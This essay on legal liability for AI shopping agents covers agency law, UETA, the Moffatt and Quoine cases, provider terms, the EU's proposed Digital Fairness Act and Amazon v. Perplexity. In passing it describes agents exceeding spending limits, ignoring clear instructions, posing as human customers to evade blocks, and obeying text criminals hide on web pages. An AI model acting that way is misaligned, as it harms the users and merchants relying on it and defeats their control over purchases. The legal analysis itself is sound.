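The buyer can also bind the company to a contract. If the buyer books a truck for $1,200, the company owes the carrier that amount. If the buyer books one for $1,600, the company may still owe the full price if its own conduct led the carrier to believe the buyer had that authority. Lawyers call this apparent authority. The company can then claim its loss from the buyer for ignoring the limit. Without apparent authority, the company owes nothing, and the carrier can claim from the buyer instead.

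Freight brokers fit this pattern loosely, because they usually sign contracts on their own account, but they have some similar duties. Federal rules require a broker to keep a record of each load and let the parties inspect it. Truckers in Overdrive's poll wanted regulators to enforce this rule.

### Why software is not an agent in this sense

Agency is a legal relationship between persons, including companies. A program can't agree to be loyal, own money or defend a lawsuit, so the Restatement treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. The company that provides the program could in principle be the user's agent. But selling someone a tool doesn't normally make the seller that person's agent, and courts have not settled whether running an AI shopping agent for a customer is closer to selling a tool or to shopping on the customer's behalf.

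The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every American state except New York, covers contracts made by software. It defines an electronic agent as a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody on either side knew about it at the time. The official comments describe the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. They also mention the possibility of programs that act autonomously, and leave courts to adapt the definition to them.

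If the food company's AI agent books a truck for $1,600 despite a $1,300 limit, the carrier has a strong argument that the company owes it $1,600. The company could recover its loss from a human buyer who made the same mistake, but when the buyer is software, the company can claim only from the software's provider, on whatever terms the provider set.

The Act does protect people from some errors. If someone orders 100 chairs instead of 10 from a shop's automated website, and the site gives no chance to correct the mistake, the buyer can cancel the order by telling the shop promptly and returning the chairs unused. But the rule covers errors an individual makes while dealing with someone else's program. It doesn't clearly apply when the buyer's own AI agent makes the error, and it doesn't apply at all when two companies' programs deal with each other.

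Another part of the Act might help more. If two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, the one that did can avoid the effect of an error in an electronic message that the procedure would have caught. A signed mandate might count as such a procedure, so a shop that agreed to check mandates and skipped the check could lose the sale. However, the drafters had transmission errors in mind, and a court might not extend the rule to an agent's bad choice.

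In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held that Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, had no right to reverse trades made during a fault on its platform. B2C2's trading program had sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake and that B2C2 must have known it, so the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when writing the program. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but the trial judge declined to say how it would apply to an AI system with "a mind of its own". It would be harder to apply to a shopping agent, whose developer usually knows nothing about the particular purchase.

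### The airline's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns software that speaks for a seller. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. But Air Canada didn't give the discount after travel, as another page of its website explained, and it refused Moffatt a refund.

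Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page of the site over another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

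The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but a shop would find its reasoning hard to avoid. If a carrier's AI agent tells the food company's agent that the truck is refrigerated, the carrier should be responsible for that statement. *Moffatt* is less helpful to someone whose own AI agent made the mistake. A shopping agent's provider also talks to its customer through software, so the duty to take care might extend to the provider. But the provider's terms usually warn that the software makes errors, which weakens any claim by the customer to have relied on it.

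### Four points in the companies' terms

A human agent's duties suggest four questions about an AI agent's terms: who is responsible for what the AI agent does, who pays for its errors, whether the company discloses payments from sellers, and what record the user can get.

OpenAI's consumer terms at the start of 2026 told users to check the output before relying on it and capped the company's total liability at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was more. Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025 made users responsible for the actions Claude takes for them, with a cap of $100 or six months' payments. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, both less than the $400 price of the unwanted chair. A free user could recover at most $100. The user would also have to show that the company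 had broken some duty, and the terms contain few. Some consumer laws override such caps.

The companies have said more about payments from sellers in announcements than in contracts. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants paid it a fee on each sale and that the fee didn't affect which products ChatGPT recommended. Anthropic promised in February 2026 that Claude would carry no advertising. A company can drop these policies more easily than a human agent can drop the duty of loyalty, and users can't easily check whether a fee influenced a recommendation.

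The table compares these terms with the card networks' rules for AI agents (Visa's as of October 24, 2026, and American Express's as of April 2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Visa | American Express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent's purchase | User, who approves each ChatGPT Wallet purchase | User | User | User, unless a claim succeeds |
| Who pays for its errors | User, apart from claims up to the cap | User, apart from claims up to the cap | User | American Express, once its protection is in force |
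| Payments from sellers | General statement about fees | Promise of no advertising | Not among the main requirements | Not among the conditions for a claim |
| Record | Downloadable chat history | Downloadable chat history | Order confirmation, available for 120 days | Signed record of the request, which goes to American Express |

None of these records matches what a human agent must keep. A chat history shows what the user asked for, but it may not show which other chairs the agent considered or why it rejected them. An order confirmation shows what the agent bought but not why. In the hotel dispute, the user needed to know whether the agent had read the reviews about the nightclub, and if anyone had a log of that, it was the provider.

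### The EU's proposed rules for agents that buy

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed making some of these duties compulsory. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies in all 27 member states without national laws to implement it. Most of the act concerns manipulative website design, influencers, games and addictive features, but Article 26 deals with software that makes contracts for consumers.

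According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), the proposed Digital Fairness Act defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions with legal effects for its user without needing human intervention. The definition includes AI agents that a person oversees, as well as simpler software that reorders household supplies. Article 26 applies to any business that offers such a system to consumers, so it covers both a shop's own assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops. It excludes financial services.

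When consumers first use an agent, they would have to choose one of three settings:

- The agent asks for confirmation before every contract.
- The agent asks only for contracts that meet criteria the consumer sets, such as those above a certain price.
- The agent never asks.

Consumers could change the setting at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent must show the main information that the law entitles a buyer to see. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, consumers keep their rights even if they choose the third setting. Article 27 would relax the information duties when both buyer and seller use automated systems.

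Under Article 26(4)(b), if the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent must disclose it and obtain the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer chose a setting that never requires it. Legal 500 calls this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". OpenAI's general statement of 2025 would not satisfy such a rule, because the agent would have to tell the consumer about the fee and get their agreement to each purchase.

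The rule would make commissions inconvenient. Suppose a consumer's agent makes 50 purchases a year and earns an average commission of $3 on 20 of them. It would have to interrupt the consumer for approval 20 times a year to keep $60. The provider could instead charge $5 a month, take no commissions, and let the agent buy without asking. Consumers who stay with the commission-funded agent might approve its requests without reading them, which would make the disclosure useless.

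The conflicts rule also would not catch every bias. GPT-5.4 and several other models in Kireyev's hotel tests favored the big chains, although nobody had paid for this. A provider that received no payment would presumably have nothing to disclose to the consumer, even though the bias could affect an independent hotel the same way a sponsored ranking would.

### Penalties and what the proposal leaves out

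A breach of Article 26 would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could investigate widespread infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In cases that national authorities handle together, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. For a provider with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including €4 billion in those countries, the Commission could impose a fine of up to €1.2 billion, and the maximum national fine would be at least €160 million.

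Fines that large would give a provider good reason to disclose its commissions, but they don't refund consumers. The duties that Legal 500 describes cover confirmation and disclosure, not who pays when an honest agent buys the wrong thing. Suppose a European consumer's agent ignores a clear instruction and orders the gray chair. If the provider offered the three settings and had no conflict of interest, it could have complied with those duties, and the consumer would need to recover the money some other way.

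European consumers often have an alternative that Americans lack, because existing EU law generally lets them withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. A shop could not normally enforce a "final sale" on the chair, though the consumer might have to pay for the return. The right has exceptions, including hotel bookings for particular dates, so it would not help the guest beside the nightclub. It also covers only consumers, so a European food company whose agent booked the wrong truck could not use it.

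The European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments must agree on a text before the proposal can become law, and as of November 12 neither had taken a position. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, which the blog describes as a short time for businesses to redesign so many websites.

### What consumer groups and industry think

European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, welcomed much of the package, but its policy adviser, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), objected in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Act as a whole leaves too much of the work to users. Article 26 is open to the same objection, since it protects consumers mainly by asking them to choose settings and confirm purchases. That suits a careful user who makes a few large purchases better than someone who bought an agent to avoid having to think about shopping.

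The size of the problem is uncertain. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year. In a checklist from March 2026, the consumer organization BEUC put the total financial harm from unfair online practices at €7.9 billion a year or more (*Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Commission's figure can be higher than BEUC's because it also includes the value of lost time. Neither figure isolates harm from AI agents, which were only starting to buy things.

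Some scholars had asked for rules of this kind. In 2025 the law professor Christoph Busch argued that an Act that assumed a human makes every purchase would be out of date from the start. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* summarizes his proposals, which included standard interfaces that let agents cancel and withdraw from contracts as well as buy. Cancellation matters because mistakes are more expensive when an agent can buy in a second but needs a human to return the goods. On the day of the proposal, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) were not yet ready to judge, in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, whether the Act would protect people who use AI agents.

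Apple, Google, TikTok and others opposed a new Act before the Commission published its text, telling the Commission that existing EU law already dealt with the harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Their argument is stronger for manipulative websites, which several EU laws already cover, than for agents that buy without asking. The general ban on misleading consumers might reach a hidden commission, but it doesn't give users a choice of confirmation settings.

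In the United States, Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft in June 2026 that would treat agents more like human professionals. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that it would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require agents to act like fiduciaries, who must by law put their clients' interests first. A fiduciary duty is broader than the EU's disclosure rule, since it could cover a choice that harms the user even when no commission is involved. Its effect would depend on who could enforce it. If only a regulator could enforce it, the person with the wrong chair would still have to argue with the provider.

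### Amazon v. Perplexity

A company's duties to its users matter little if stores can block its agent. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon had already told Perplexity to stop, and complained that Comet was disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued.

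Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The case depended on whether Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers, which depended on how Comet works.

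According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Perplexity's browser runs on the customer's own computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would. When the customer asks the assistant to find something, it takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions on where to go next, and the browser carries them out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others stressed in a brief supporting Perplexity that its servers never contact Amazon's directly.

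On August 4 the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the order. It reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the customer accesses Amazon with the tool's help. In the court's view, receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not count as entering Amazon's servers. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for using an AI agent. It added that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

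The decision is narrow. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges limited it to the facts before them, said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, including in tort. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. The result might differ for an agent that loads the shop's pages from its provider's data center, because the provider's own computers would then be contacting the shop.

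Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place and the case returned to the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September 21 Amazon had filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Because the ruling depended heavily on how Comet works, a different account of the facts could change the outcome. Amazon had also blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store. The ruling doesn't require shops to let agents in, so Amazon can still use technical barriers.

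Perplexity benefits in two ways from the idea that its assistant is a tool. On this view, the customer is the one who enters Amazon, so Perplexity hasn't trespassed, and the customer is also the one who buys, so they have to live with the purchase. The court did not decide the second point, but a provider will find it convenient to cite the first when a user complains about a purchase.

### Should a marketplace choose which agents may enter?

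Marketplaces have good reasons to control access. Amazon refunds customers under its guarantee, so it bears part of the cost when an outside agent orders badly. Shops also need to keep out bots that attack their sites or test stolen cards. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission identified another risk in an earlier review of consumer law. A contract that an agent makes beyond what its user consented to may be invalid, which gives some traders a reason to refuse agents altogether.

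But marketplaces also have selfish reasons to ban outside agents. Amazon sells advertising beside its search results and offers its own shopping assistant, and an outside agent may ignore the ads and compete with the assistant. Suppose outside agents' orders lead to extra returns that cost a shop $1 an order on average. A shop worried only about returns could charge the agents' providers $1 an order or ask for a deposit. If each order also bypasses advertising worth $5, the shop would rather ban the agents and give returns as the reason. An outsider can't easily tell which motive a shop has, but a shop that refuses a provider's offer to pay for the returns is probably protecting something else.

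Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, saw no easy answer. Website operators need some legal power to keep out hostile traffic, but they will claim more than they need. If they rely on terms of service instead of hacking laws, their customers carry the legal risk, and few people read the terms of every site they visit.

Visa's and Mastercard's identity systems help a shop trust an agent, but they also help the shop refuse it. An agent that expects to be refused has a reason to pose as a human customer, as Amazon accused Comet of doing. Agents will identify themselves reliably only if doing so doesn't get honest ones banned.

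Warner's draft bill would address this by requiring large platforms to admit authorized outside agents "on the same terms as a user" (Davis Wright Tremaine (2026)). Combined with a registry, this would let whoever runs the registry, rather than the marketplace, decide which agents get in. These terms may be too generous, though, because software can send thousands of requests in the time a person takes to open one page. Shops would need to be able to limit an agent's speed and suspend one that causes fraud, and the agent's provider would need some way to appeal. The draft would also weaken a marketplace's incentive to guarantee purchases, unless the marketplace could recover its losses from the agents it must admit.

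### Where the loss should fall

The user, the agent's provider, the merchant and the payment network could each be made to pay for an agent's error. Wagman's test, which asks who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, is a better way to choose among them than asking whose agent it was. But that party may have no money, so ability to pay matters too.

Visa's rule makes the user pay, and the electronic transactions law implies roughly the same. This is simple because a merchant can rely on an order without investigating what the user wanted. The user also writes the instructions and knows best what they mean. Someone who asks for "a nice chair" could prevent a disappointing purchase by taking ten seconds to write a better description, and a refund would remove the reason to do so.

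The rule works badly when the instructions were clear. Suppose one purchase in 50 goes wrong, and the provider could prevent three-quarters of these errors with an extra check of each order against the request, at a cost of 50 cents a purchase. A user who values time at $20 an hour and spends three minutes checking the order would use a dollar's worth of time and lose much of the benefit of having an agent. But if the user bears the loss, the provider gains nothing from paying for its cheaper check except perhaps a better reputation. That gain may be small, since participants in Anthropic's Project Deal didn't notice when they had a weaker agent.

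The value of the check depends on whether the shop takes the chair back. If the sale is final, the user may lose up to $400, and preventing 1.5 errors in every 100 purchases saves up to $6 a purchase. If the shop takes the chair back and resells it, the mistake costs only shipping and handling, say $60, so the check saves 90 cents a purchase. The check is still worth making, but the shop can cut the cost of each error by 85% by accepting returns, a bigger reduction than the provider's check achieves. It would be sensible for the shop to accept the return and the provider to pay the $60, which leaves the shop no worse off than if the agent had never ordered.

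Making the provider pay also has drawbacks. Providers would raise their prices, so careful users would subsidize careless ones, and some users would blame the agent for choices they regretted. A provider needs a record of the original request to defend itself. It would normally hold both that record and the log of what the agent did, so it could withhold whatever hurt its case. When human agents fail to keep proper accounts, courts have long resolved doubts against them. Applying the same presumption to providers would give them a reason to keep complete logs and show them to users.

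A merchant can prevent errors that start on its own pages, such as a false description or a "final sale" notice in small print, more cheaply than anyone else can. *Moffatt* supports holding it responsible for its own chatbot as well. The merchant can do little about errors inside the buyer's agent unless the order comes with a signed mandate. If the mandate is for a black chair and the order is for a gray one, a program could catch the mismatch at almost no cost. A merchant that accepts mandates and ships the gray chair anyway should bear some of the loss.

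A payment network needs someone else's evidence to tell whether a chair matches a request, but it decides which providers may register and can cut them off. It is also the party most able to pay quickly. American Express has accepted this role in principle, with conditions.

| Who would pay | Errors it can prevent cheaply | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|
| User | Vague requests, careless approval | Small losses only |
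| Agent's provider | Ignored instructions, obeying text that criminals hide on web pages | High for large companies, doubtful for small developers |
| Merchant | False listings, unclear return terms, mistakes by its own selling agent | Usually up to the price of the goods |
| Payment network | Registration of careless or penniless providers | High, and it can collect from others |

By this test the provider should normally pay when its agent ignores a clear instruction, the user when the instruction was vague, and the merchant when its own information was wrong. Because small providers may be unable to pay, the network that registered them should cover what they can't. The network would then have a strong reason to check providers' finances before registering them, just as the banks that process card payments have a reason to check shops' finances.

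The sums are manageable for ordinary shopping. If a small provider's agents make 100,000 purchases a year, and one purchase in 200 has an error that costs $60, the provider would owe $30,000 a year. A deposit of $10,000 would cover about four months of errors. The same deposit would cover only a fifth of one $50,000 truckload, so an agent that hires carriers would need a larger deposit, cargo insurance, or a broker.
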